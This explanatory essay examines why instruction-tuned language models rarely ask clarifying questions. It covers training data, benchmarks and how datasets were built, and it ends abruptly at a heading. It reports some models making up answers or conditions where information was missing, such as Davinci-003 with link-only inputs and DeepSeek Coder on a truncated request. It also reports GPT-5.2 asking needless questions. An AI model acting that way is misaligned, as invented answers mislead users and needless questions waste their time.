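# Clarifying questions in instruction-tuning data: how rare they are, and how far that explains models that seldom ask

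## What does a language model copy in supervised instruction tuning?

Instruction tuning turns a language model that can only continue text into one that responds to requests. Developers collect requests, pair each with a response they consider good, and train the model to reproduce the responses. When a request could mean several things, assistants trained this way tend to pick one meaning and answer, where a person might have asked which was meant. One explanation is that the responses they learned from also pick one meaning and answer.

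Take the request "Translate 'You are invited' into Spanish." English leaves open whether "you" is one person or several, a man or a woman, a friend or a stranger. Spanish has different wordings for these. A developer could put the request into the training data in at least two ways:

| Request | Target |
|---|---|
| Translate "You are invited" into Spanish. | Estás invitado. |
| Translate "You are invited" into Spanish. | Who is the invitation for: one person or several, men or women, and do you know them well? |

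"Estás invitado" is the right way to invite one man the writer knows well. Someone inviting two aunts needs a different sentence but may not know enough Spanish to notice that this one is wrong.

Each row is a training record. The response half of a record is the target, and the person or model that wrote it is the demonstrator. A collection of such records is an instruction dataset. The lower row has a clarifying-question target, meaning one that asks what the user wants instead of completing the task. (The demonstrator had a further option, which was to list all the Spanish forms and explain when to use each. That target is still an answer. It covers every reading and asks nothing.)

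### Where the copying happens

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of general text. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to answer a user. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* illustrates this in its *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter with the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. So a base model can produce plenty of questions, but they only extend a pattern in the text.

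Supervised fine-tuning comes next, and in this stage the model learns to copy targets. The objective is still next-token prediction, but on different data. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. The RLHF Book estimates that an excellent starting point needs around one million prompts, with quickly diminishing returns after that. The model's behaviour also soon changes. One of the book's suggested exercises trains a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a human-written dataset. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and then stops.

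In preference training, people or other models judge which of two or more responses is better, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. Some developers first fit a reward model to these judgments and then apply reinforcement learning. Others use a method such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the model directly on pairs of responses. Many recipes end with a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program computes the reward, for instance by running unit tests on code. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on this last stage, that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste by using a learned judge to score responses, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgment by using a program to score them.

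In practice, a base model may already have been trained on instruction data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, described a family of models and released the data and checkpoints from every stage of training. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens and a stage for long documents, and then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. They deliberately included instruction data in the midtraining mix, so the base model had been trained on requests paired with responses before fine-tuning began. Comparing such a base model with its fine-tuned successor therefore doesn't isolate the effect of instruction data. They also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. If a model trained this way seldom asked clarifying questions,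 supervised fine-tuning could hardly explain it, but the midtraining data still might.

### What a record holds

A record is a list of messages, each with a role. It may start with a system message that gives general instructions, and then it has the user's message and the assistant's. Software joins the messages into one string of tokens, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends.

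In supervised instruction tuning, a model normally learns to copy only the assistant's part of a conversation. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the tokens in the data, and developers set the loss to zero on everything the user wrote. The model reads the user's request but isn't trained to produce it. This matters especially for questions, because instruction datasets are full of them but nearly all are in the user's part, where they don't train the model to ask questions itself.

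*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) departs from the usual practice by computing the loss on the instruction as well as the response. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes a more general scheme with separate adjustable weights for prompt and response tokens, which the usual practice sets to zero and one. Part of the motivation is a concern that full weight on the response could lead to overfitting on common response patterns. Always answering would be a very common pattern. Still, putting weight on the prompt would not obviously help a model learn to ask clarifying questions, because it would be learning to write users' questions in the user's role.

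The model also learns to produce the marker that ends each target. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) placed an end-of-text marker after every assistant message, and in use the response stops when the model produces this marker. A clarifying-question target therefore teaches the model both to word a question and to stop before the task is done. The target in the upper row of the table teaches it to stop once it has given a translation.

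Records can have one turn or several. Of the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues compared in 2023, nine averaged exactly 1.0 turns. The others were Open Assistant at 1.6, Baize at 3.1 and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users, at 3.2. These datasets are now old, but they clearly show both formats. If a single-turn record has a clarifying question as its target, it ends there, without the user's reply or the finished work. A multi-turn record can include the request, the question, the reply, and a translation that fits the reply.

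Whether the model learns to ask from such a conversation depends on which assistant messages the training code includes in the loss. The RLHF Book describes two common choices. Some developers compute the loss on every assistant message, as Wang and colleagues did, which makes the clarifying question a training target. Others compute it only on the final assistant message. The earlier question is then only context, and the model practices answering after a clarification but not asking for one. Developers can avoid this by splitting a conversation into several records, each ending at a different assistant message. Two teams could therefore train on the same conversations and give their models different numbers of clarifying-question targets.

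### Which questions count

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) defines ambiguous, incomplete and inconsistent programming requests, and its definitions also apply to other kinds of request. Let $H$ be the set of all solutions that satisfy the stated requirements, and $H^*$ the set that the user would accept. A request is ambiguous if $H^*$ is a proper subset of $H$, meaning that some solution meets every stated requirement and is still wrong. It is incomplete if adding a missing requirement would shrink $H$ to $H^*$, so every incomplete request is also ambiguous. It is inconsistent if the requirements contradict each other, which leaves $H$ empty.

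"Return list with elements incremented by a number" is one of their examples. Which number? Any choice fits the words.

In these terms, a clarifying question is one whose answer moves the model from $H$ towards $H^*$. The answer settles what the request means or supplies a detail needed to carry it out. A follow-up question continues a conversation that is already understood. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in human conversation. If a student says she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher replies "Oh, like a head girl?", the teacher is asking a clarifying question. If someone says that friends are upset about her leaving for a new job, and a supporter asks whether she is happy about the job, the supporter is asking a follow-up question.

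Shaikh and colleagues mention a quick way to tell clarifying questions from follow-ups, which is to put "Ok" in front of the question and see whether it sounds natural. They credit the test to Benotti and Blackburn's *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (2021), which in turn credits a 2003 paper by Malte Gabsdil. If Lara says there are only two people in the class, "Ok, two people?" is an odd reply because the speaker accepts the statement and then queries it, so "Two people?" is a clarifying question. If a sergeant reports an accident, "Ok. Who is hurt?" sounds natural, so "Who is hurt?" is a follow-up.

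The plain test fails on the kind of question that matters most for assistants. "O.K. Is the invitation for one person or several?" sounds fine, but it is a clarifying question about the translation. Benotti and Blackburn noticed the same problem in a dialogue where one person tells another how to draw a line and the other replies, "Ok. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" The test fails because "ok" can mean that the listener is paying attention, has heard the words, has identified what they refer to, or has done what the speaker asked, and only the last leaves nothing to clarify.

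They repair the test by replacing "O.K." with evidence that the listener has completed the action. "Ok, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" is weird, as it should be. The repaired test works well on requests to a language model. After "I have translated it," the question "Is the invitation for one person or several?" comes too late or reveals that the translation was a guess, but "Shall I do the rest of the card?" is fine.

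That last question is a closing offer of help, and the repaired test classifies it as a follow-up. Closing offers make clarifying questions harder to count. In a sample record in the RLHF Book, the user asks how the assistant is doing. In the target response, the assistant says it is only a computer program and ends with "How can I assist you today?", which clarifies nothing. Rhetorical questions also complicate the count. An explanation of baking may include "Why does bread rise?" and then discuss yeast, with no reply expected.

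Counting question marks also misses some clarification requests. Benotti and Blackburn cite corpus studies in which people most often made these requests in declarative form. For example, "I need to know who the invitation is for" requests clarification without a question mark. Counting can produce false positives too, since the correct Spanish translation of "Are you ready?" has two question marks but is not a question to the user.

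The accuracy of a count of clarifying questions depends on the instructions given to the classifier. When Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4 label conversations without worked examples, it often confused clarifications with follow-ups. Its F1 score on clarifications, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.40 out of 1. With examples in the prompt, the score rose to 0.85.

A response can both complete the task and ask a clarifying question, for example by translating the sentence for one man and asking whether that was the intended reader. Such a response counts toward a model's asking rate, which is the share of responses to a given kind of request that contain a clarifying question. When used as a training target, though, it is not a clarifying-question target in the strict sense, because it completes the task.

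### The imitation hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that instruction-tuned models seldom ask clarifying questions because the target responses in their instruction datasets almost never contain them. This combines three claims, any of which could be wrong while the others hold. The first is that clarifying questions are rare in the target responses. The second is that fine-tuning carries this rarity over into the model's clarification policy, which is its choice between asking and answering for a given request. The third is that this policy survives any later training.

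Instruction data could teach a model to guess in two ways. If a dataset pairs many ambiguous requests with confident answers, the model learns to guess directly from those examples. If the dataset contains hardly any ambiguous requests, the model applies to unclear requests the habit of answering that it learned on clear ones. Wu and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for code. They suggest that the tendency to write a program whatever the quality of the request "likely stems" from datasets built on the assumption that instructions are always precise enough. In their example, the request breaks off mid-sentence, saying that the function should return True if the list has two distinct elements that... DeepSeek Coder, an open code-writing model, made up a condition and wrote a function that looks for duplicates. The alternative response in their comparison points out that the description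 seems incomplete and asks for the rest.

One rival to the imitation explanation is that models miss the ambiguity. If so, a model that writes "Estás invitado" has not noticed that it had a choice, and being more willing to ask would not help. The other rival is that preference training and reward discourage questions. Judges may prefer a response that goes ahead with the task, and a unit test fails any response that contains a question where the code should be. Shaikh and colleagues initially suspected a combination of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which would make both imitation and reward responsible.

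A developer can test the explanations against each other by adding ambiguous requests to the instruction dataset with clarifying questions as the target responses, while leaving the clear requests with complete answers. If imitation is the main cause, the model should ask more often when requests are ambiguous and still seldom ask when they are clear. A modest number of new records might be enough, since the model could already tell the requests apart and lacked only examples of asking. The gain should also last through later training, unless that training discourages asking.

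If models can't recognize the ambiguity, training on the same records should teach them to ask at the wrong times. A model that can't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones may learn to ask more often in general, and will then bother users whose requests were clear. Otherwise, it will learn to ask when it sees some surface sign, such as a sentence that breaks off, and will keep guessing when the ambiguity takes another form.

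If models seldom ask because of preference training and reward, the new targets should raise the asking rate after fine-tuning, but it would fall again in the later stages. The lasting fix would be to change what the judges reward.

These predictions do not fully separate the explanations. A record that pairs an ambiguous request with a question is both an example of asking and a labelled example of ambiguity, so a model might learn to recognise ambiguity from records meant to test whether it already could. If it asks well-aimed questions after such training, it may have been imitating data that lacked questions, or it may have been failing to notice ambiguity until the new records taught it to. It would be better evidence for imitation if the model also asked about kinds of ambiguity absent from the new records, or if very few records had a large effect. The effects of imitation and preference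 training are also hard to separate. In many recipes, judges compare responses from the fine-tuned model itself, so if that model never asks, judges cannot prefer a question.

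## How often do instruction-tuned models ask for clarification?

The imitation hypothesis and its rivals all try to explain why models seldom ask for clarification. In 2024 most assistants seldom asked, but that is now true of only some. GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from the summer of 2025, usually ask when someone wants advice and has plainly left out a detail that the advice depends on. Llama 4, from the spring of that year, seldom asks on the same requests. GPT-5 also asks too little when the request is for code. An explanation therefore has to cover both a low asking rate and a large difference between instruction-tuned models.

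### Clarification in chat logs

The most direct evidence about ordinary use comes from logs. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted clarifications in three sets of English conversations. The largest had 55,344 conversations, one per user, from WildChat, where people got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to let researchers collect their conversations. The other sets were 13,100 conversations from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that also ran on OpenAI's models, and 490 from MultiWOZ, where both speakers are human and one plays the assistant.

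The study classifies each message by what it does for mutual understanding. Suppose a user types "Write a story." The assistant can write one, which simply takes the conversation forward. It can ask whether the user wants just the story or a plan too, which is a clarification. Or it can supply both a plan and a story, which Shaikh and colleagues call an over-response because it goes beyond what the user reasonably asked for. If the user then objects that they only wanted the story, that message is a repair. (The clarification category is a little wider than clarifying questions, since it also takes in messages that clear up a misunderstanding without asking anything.)

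GPT-4o-mini did the labelling. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages from 30 conversations by hand. They disagreed considerably at first over clarifications and follow-ups, but after discussing them and relabelling, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Against their final labels, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 of 0.75 across the categories and 0.67 on clarifications. Only seven of the messages were clarifications, so an F1 of 0.67 means that GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled between one and seven of the other 101 as clarifications. That is a false-alarm rate of 1% to 7%, and the study's main results on clarification are rates of 2% and 6%. The results can therefore show that clarification is uncommon, but they can't support fine comparisons between small percentages.

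| | WildChat and Bing Chat (model as assistant) | MultiWOZ (person as assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that over-respond | 45% | 5% |
| User turns that repair or reformulate | 23% | 7% |

Nearly half of the models' turns gave more than the user had asked for. This can substitute for asking a question, as in the translation that lists every Spanish form, because a user who receives both a plan and a story has the one they wanted. But judging by the last row, it often fails, since chatbot users spent almost a quarter of their turns correcting the assistant or restating what they had said. Misunderstandings also tended to recur in WildChat, where 12% of conversations showed a sign of misunderstanding at the first turn, but after one such turn the chance of another was 30%.

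### Which people to compare models with

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. The humans in that comparison are the users, at 6% against the models' 2%. But a user who has just received a page of explanation may well need to ask what a sentence in it meant, while the assistant had only a line or two of instructions to interpret. A better comparison is with people doing the assistant's job, and those who did it in MultiWOZ clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models.

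That comparison also calls for caution, because the 2% for human assistants probably leaves out many of the clarifying questions they asked. MultiWOZ conversations involve tasks like booking a restaurant or a train, and a person taking a booking has to ask how large the party is. That is a clarifying question in the sense used here, but the study counts questions that seek additional information as follow-ups. The human assistants asked many more follow-ups than the models did. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many as their assistants, compared with 1.7 times in MultiWOZ. The 2% also represents only about ten messages, since the study lists one assistant message per MultiWOZ conversation.

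A deeper problem is that the two sets contain different requests, which the researchers themselves give as a reason why direct comparison is difficult. Let $q$ be the share of requests that are ambiguous, $a$ the asking rate on those requests, and $b$ the asking rate on clear ones. The rate over all requests is then

$$r = qa + (1-q)b.$$

Suppose an assistant never asks about clear requests, so $b$ is zero. Its overall rate will be 2% if one request in fifty is ambiguous and it asks about all of those, or if one in five is ambiguous and it asks about a tenth of them. The first policy is excellent and the second is poor, but we can't distinguish them from a log that records only $r$. And $q$ surely differs between crowdworkers with a booking task and strangers typing whatever comes to mind.

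A fair comparison would give the same requests to a person and a model. *Grounding Gaps* came closer to this by having models take over one side of human conversations. The models produced 77.5% fewer grounding acts (clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements combined) than people did. Without human answers, the next best option is to measure $a$ directly by giving models only requests that call for a clarifying question.

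### Real requests that led to trouble

Shaikh and colleagues built such a test, called Rifts, from WildChat. They trained a small model to predict, from the user's opening request alone, how the user would carry on after the assistant's reply. Of the requests it predicted correctly, they kept the 1,740 where it was most confident. In 871 of these, the user went on to correct the assistant, restate the request or seek clarification. Under the benchmark's rules, the right response to these 871 requests is to clarify. They include "I need to remove a heart" and pieces of code with no instruction.

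On the test portion, seven models from 2024 and early 2025 asked for clarification, on average, in 2.0% of cases where users had gone on to correct or restate, and in 3.1% where users had gone on to seek clarification. OpenAI's o3-mini asked most often (4.1% and 8.2%) and Llama 3.1 70B least often (0% and 0.7%). These figures are much stronger evidence of reluctance than the logs, because the requests had caused trouble and the average asking rate still stayed close to 2%.

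They don't show that the models should have asked every time. "What causes tailbone pain?" is also among the 871, and most people who type that want an answer rather than a question. A request isn't ambiguous just because the user later wanted something explained. But when a user pastes code without instructions, a clarifying question is probably the best reply.

The models could word a clarifying question but seldom decided to ask one. In another experiment, the predictor decided for each request whether to add an instruction telling Llama 3.1 8B to ask for clarification or to follow up. Llama's accuracy on the whole benchmark rose to 54%, compared with 27% for the best model without such help.

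Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, gave the same 871 requests to five small open models and found that they differed widely in how often they asked for clarification. Each model produced ten responses per request, and GPT-4o judged whether at least one contained a clarifying question. Llama-8B-Instruct asked about the fewest requests, 124 (14%), and Qwen3-8B about the most, 382 (44%). One user had written that they could not activate their file "in jango". Qwen asked whether this meant Django, a tool for building websites, or something else. Llama said it would guess and listed fixes for Django.

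These percentages count every request that drew a question in at least one of ten attempts, so 14% for Llama and 44% for Qwen3-8B are upper limits on how often the models asked. If every request had been equally likely to draw a question, Llama would have asked in about 1.5% of its responses and Qwen3-8B in about 5.6%. Some requests surely draw questions more readily than others, which would make the true rates higher. The 1.5% estimate is reasonably close to the result of the Rifts test, where Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification on about 1% of such requests. Both models are instruction-tuned and the same size, but Qwen3-8B asked at least once about roughly three times as many requests as Llama.

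### When the missing detail is obvious

The best evidence that some models have changed comes from Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*. Their benchmark covers six behaviours that they think help people stay in control of their own decisions, including asking clarifying questions. GPT-4.1 wrote and rated 3,000 candidate requests for each behaviour. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and used clustering to pick 500 varied ones. For clarifying questions, they told GPT-4.1 to write as a user who has the missing information but hasn't shared it, and to make it "extremely obvious" what was missing. In one example, a traveller with a hotel downtown and a budget of $100 a day asks where to find authentic local food without naming the city.

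OpenAI's o3 scored each response out of 10. A response got 0 if it contained neither a clarifying question nor a statement that amounted to one. A response that did ask lost 4 points if it missed the most important unknown, 3 if the question was confusing, and 2 if it didn't explain why the information mattered. The final score is the average over 500 requests, as a percentage of the maximum.

Such a score gives only a range for how often a model asked. A response gets 0 if it contains no question and 1 to 10 if it does, so the asking rate is at least the score and at most ten times the score. GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode scored 81.4%, so it asked in at least 81% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 62.2%. If its typical question was on target but unexplained, which earns 8 points, it asked in about 78% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.4%, so it asked in at most about 4%.

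The mean over 25 models was 24.2%, which describes hardly any of them. Twelve scored below 10%. Sturgeon and colleagues describe these as virtually never asking, which is likely but doesn't strictly follow for the upper ones: a model with a score of 8.7% could have asked quite often if its questions were nearly worthless. The comparison within each developer is more informative:

| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
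|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.4% | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 77.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.1% | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 62.2% |
| xAI | Grok 3 (February 2025) | 33.5% | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 78.3% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (September 2024) | 5.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 10.8% |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 3.7% | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 2.5% |

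All the models answered the same 500 requests, so the differences between them can't come from the share of ambiguous requests. The differences are also too large to attribute to the judge. Three other models judged 20 of the 25 models and ranked them in almost the same order on this behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99.

The increase wasn't steady. Anthropic's June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.1%, and the October version scored 66.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February, scored 31.4%. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which scored 35.3%, and within two days o3, which scored 4.3%. Instruction tuning as such can't explain changes this large. If imitation is the cause, the target responses must have changed between the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether they did.

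Small additions to the prompt can also lower a high score. The October version's score dropped with almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant or keep to a word limit. Many products put similar text before every conversation, so a benchmark run without it may overstate how often their users are asked for clarification.

Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 to see how much such instructions matter, using 100 requests per behaviour. One system message told the model to support the user's autonomy, and another told it to be direct and avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. For clarifying questions, they report only the difference between the two scores. All nine models scored higher under the first message, by 13 points on average, ranging from 5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 must therefore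 have scored at least 22% under the first message, and asked at least that often. These results don't show how often the models ask when given neither message.

### Agents and code in 2026

Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. A wrong guess early on can spoil every later step, so asking a question is more useful for an agent than for a chatbot. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks on a simulated company's computer system, with either the goal or a needed input missing. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated user, who would reply with the missing information. Three models from late 2025 each ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

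These rates are per session, and a session can contain dozens of actions, so they aren't comparable with the 2% of turns in chat logs. The 100 sessions also covered only seven tasks, and other tasks might have given quite different figures. Still, the difference between a model that asks in half of such sessions and one that never asks is large.

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", although it asked nothing in 48 of 100 sessions in which every request was missing information. The label has some basis. The tasks come from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details removed, and in some of them an agent can succeed despite the gap, so a question may waste the user's time. *LHAW* used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions. Among trials with at least one question, it flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's trials and too little clarification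 in 31% of those by Gemini models. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have asked some needless questions while leaving many gaps without a question.

Agents also asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. In a separate experiment on different tasks, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points. When the goal was missing, supplying it a tenth of the way through raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 0.40 to 0.78, while supplying it halfway through raised it only to 0.44. An asking rate per session counts a question asked too late to help the same as one asked at the start.

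Studies of code generation still usually find that models ask too few questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) compares the number of questions a model asks about an ambiguous programming request with the number the request needs according to its annotations. Nearly all models ask too few, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls far short. Letting models reason at length before they answer can make their code correct more often, but it doesn't lead them to ask more. Models ask even less when a short factual question has more than one meaning. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found clarifying questions in at most about 5% of answers to such questions.

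GPT-5 can score 78% on *HumanAgencyBench* and still fall short on code because the two tests have different requirements. In *HumanAgencyBench*, the missing information is obvious, and one good question earns full marks. A programming request may need several questions about details the user never thought to mention, so a model that asks one and then starts writing will fall short. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 8.7% on the advice requests in *HumanAgencyBench* but asked more than other models on *ClarifyCodeBench*, although many of its questions missed the key ambiguity. How a model handles clarification on one kind of request is evidently a poor guide to how it does so on another.

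## How many clarifying questions do instruction datasets contain?

The imitation hypothesis holds only if clarifying questions are rare in the responses that models learn to imitate. They were almost certainly rare in the open datasets of 2022 and 2023, but most of the evidence is about how people built the datasets, and little comes from counting. The best count is for UltraChat, a large set of simulated conversations. At most about 12% of them contain a clarifying question, and the true share is probably far lower.

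At each step of building a dataset, someone can remove an ambiguous request or answer it without asking what it means. Both choices leave out the clarifying question, but only answering gives the model an example of guessing. The table shows how seven of the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues compared were made, and the sizes of the versions they used.

| Dataset | Records | Source of the requests | Source of the targets |
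|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 96,913 | Older language datasets, with new written instructions | Answers in those datasets |
| Flan V2 | 100,000 (a sample) | Older language datasets, with new written instructions | Answers in those datasets |
| Self-Instruct | 82,439 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | Davinci-003, a later OpenAI model | Davinci-003 |
| Dolly | 15,011 | People | People |
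| OpenAssistant | 34,795 | People | People |
| ShareGPT | 168,864 | Chatbot users | Various chatbots |

### Labelled tasks turned into requests

Before instruction tuning, researchers built many datasets for single language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Each item had an input and a correct answer. Google researchers made FLAN, the forerunner of Flan V2, by writing templates around such items. A template might put "Is this review positive or negative?" after the review and use the stored answer as the target. Super-NaturalInstructions was built in much the same way but has a longer definition of each task.

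In these datasets, someone wrote each request to fit an existing answer, so no demonstrator ever read a request and decided whether to ask about it. If an old translation dataset pairs "You are invited" with "Estás invitado", that Spanish sentence becomes the target, and the other Spanish forms don't appear.

Clarifying questions can get into a dataset built from templates only through a source dataset that is itself about clarification, such as ClariQ, which pairs vague search requests with clarifying questions. One template could show the model a request and a question and ask whether the question would help. The target is then "yes" or "no", and the clarifying question is in the user's part, where the model doesn't learn to produce it. Another template could tell the model to write a question that would clarify the request. The target is then a clarifying question, but the user asked for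 it, so the model practices wording such questions and not deciding to ask one when the user wanted something else. A dataset built from templates could therefore contain thousands of clarifying questions but no target in which the model chooses to ask one.

### Targets written by models

Self-Instruct began in 2022 with 175 tasks that researchers wrote by hand, each with an instruction and a worked example. A program then used GPT-3 to add to them:

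1. The program picks eight instructions from the pool and shows them to GPT-3, which continues the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 judges whether each new instruction is a classification task.
3. GPT-3 writes an input for the instruction, if it needs one, and then an output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and an input to match.
4. The program drops an instruction that shares too much wording with an existing one, or that mentions images or graphs. It also drops duplicate records, and records that give the same input different outputs.

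No filter looks for questions, so a clarifying question would have survived if GPT-3 had written one. But GPT-3 had little reason to, because in step 3 it supplies whatever the user left out. Given only "Translate the following sentence", a real assistant would have to wait for the sentence, but here GPT-3 makes one up and translates it. The last rule in step 4 also removes a useful sign of ambiguity. If GPT-3 had translated "You are invited" once for a man and once for two women, both outputs would have been right, but the program would have treated them as a contradiction.

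According to Wang and colleagues, this was the plain version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. A habit of answering from earlier instruction training therefore can't explain its targets. It wrote answers because the examples in its prompt had an output field containing an answer.

Stanford researchers simplified the procedure in 2023 to make Alpaca, and their prompt to Davinci-003 came close to ruling out clarifying questions. It required instructions that a language model could complete, inputs with realistic data instead of placeholders, and appropriate responses of under 100 words. Some requests still lacked necessary information. In a number of records, the input is only a link to a web page, which Davinci-003 could not open. Volunteers who later cleaned the dataset reported that the model had often made up an answer in such cases. These answers are examples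 of guessing where an assistant should have asked the user to paste the text.

Two related datasets also relied on models to write their data. For Unnatural Instructions, researchers showed a model three examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and had it write a fourth, so the records copy the form of the labelled tasks. Its targets are the shortest on average of the twelve datasets. GPT4-Alpaca reuses Alpaca's requests with targets from GPT-4. Comparing its targets with the originals would be an easy way to find out whether a stronger model asks more clarifying questions given the same requests.

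### What the human demonstrators were told

Human demonstrators can ask when they don't understand a prompt, but whether they do depends a lot on their instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe many later projects followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected target responses for about 13,000 prompts. It asked the contractors to do their best to infer what the user wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. A mildly ambiguous prompt would therefore get a best guess as its target instead of a clarifying question, and a very unclear one would get no target. For example, one of OpenAI's sample prompts, made up to resemble real ones, reads in full "start with where". Under these instructions, a contractor would either guess what it meant or skip it.

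The contractors also tagged prompts that they found ambiguous. Among the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 5.1% had this tag, or about 650 if the share holds for the whole training set. (OpenAI changed the tags during the project, so not every prompt had every tag.) Clarifying questions could therefore have made up an estimated 5% of the targets, if the contractors had asked about each of these prompts and no others.

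Ambiguous prompts were more common in the data for training the reward model, at 7.9%. Users wrote 80% of the reward-model prompts but only 11% of the fine-tuning prompts, and contractors wrote the rest. Contractors seem to have written clearer prompts than users did, so the supervised fine-tuning data offered fewer occasions to ask a clarifying question.

OpenAI's instructions to the contractors who rated the finished models listed asking for clarification as a helpful response to an instruction that was "too confusing". They also listed answering the question that users meant to ask, even if they had asked it badly. The contractors who wrote the targets may have had similar advice at some point, since OpenAI revised its instructions during the project. But OpenAI has not released the targets, so outsiders can't count the questions in them.

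*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the contractors, who were not the users, could misread what a user meant by a prompt.

The volunteers who wrote OpenAssistant's data received much stronger advice. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the guidelines for this public project, in which over 13,500 volunteers took part. The guidelines told volunteers writing as the assistant to ask for clarification if a request was unclear, and not to answer it if the answer could be wrong for someone who meant it another way. In the Spanish translation, "Estás invitado" is wrong for a user who is inviting two aunts, so a volunteer who followed these guidelines would have asked for clarification.

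However, the same guidelines told volunteers who wrote the opening prompts not to submit any "without a clear request". Other volunteers checked each prompt and could label it as lacking one, and human moderators reviewed prompts with that label. The project removed prompts that failed this review before anyone replied to them, so the volunteers who had been told to ask about unclear requests saw fewer of them. "Translate 'You are invited' into Spanish" would still have passed because it contains a clear request, though a volunteer who knew no Spanish would miss its ambiguity.

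The way volunteers worked probably discouraged questions too. Each task was to write a single message, so if one volunteer asked who the invitation was for, a different one might have to reply and invent the answer. Volunteers also earned points, and an assistant message could earn many more if others ranked it highly. They were supposed to rank replies by how well they satisfied the user's request, which favours an answer, but also by how well they followed the guidelines, which favours a question if the request was unclear. It isn't obvious which criterion usually mattered more. A developer who trains only on the top-ranked reply to each message will exclude any clarifying question ranked below it.

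An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), set out a similar ideal. It defined a helpful assistant partly as one that asks clarifying questions. When the assistant needs more information, it will "ask relevant follow-up questions and obtain necessary details." But the first item in the definition is that the assistant should make a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, and a model that always answers can satisfy that item.

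In 2021, this definition led to 14 fictional conversations rather than a large set of demonstrations. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations, about 4,600 words in all, and described the writing as ad hoc. They placed the conversations before the user's message as a prompt. The researchers then used context distillation, fine-tuning a model to behave without the prompt as it had with it. Whether that model asked clarifying questions would depend on its pretraining and on the 14 conversations, a set so small that one clarifying question would be a prominent example.

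The people who wrote the Dolly dataset mostly had no one to ask for clarification. In 2023 Databricks, a software company, invited its employees to write both prompts and responses, in categories modelled on those of InstructGPT. An employee who writes both already knows what the request means. Partway through, the company let employees answer colleagues' prompts, but asked them to rephrase the prompt and to choose only ones they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. Both conditions make clarifying questions less likely, because rephrasing removes ambiguity and an employee who isn't sure what a colleague wants can pick another prompt.

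LIMA, a 2023 dataset from Meta, has only 1,000 carefully chosen records. Meta's researchers wrote a quarter of them and took the rest from websites such as Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. From Stack Exchange they used highly rated questions that made sense from the title alone, with the top answer as the target. They then discarded answers under 1,200 characters. A clarifying question is nearly always shorter than that, so the filter would have removed it even if it had been the top answer.

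### Conversations with chatbots

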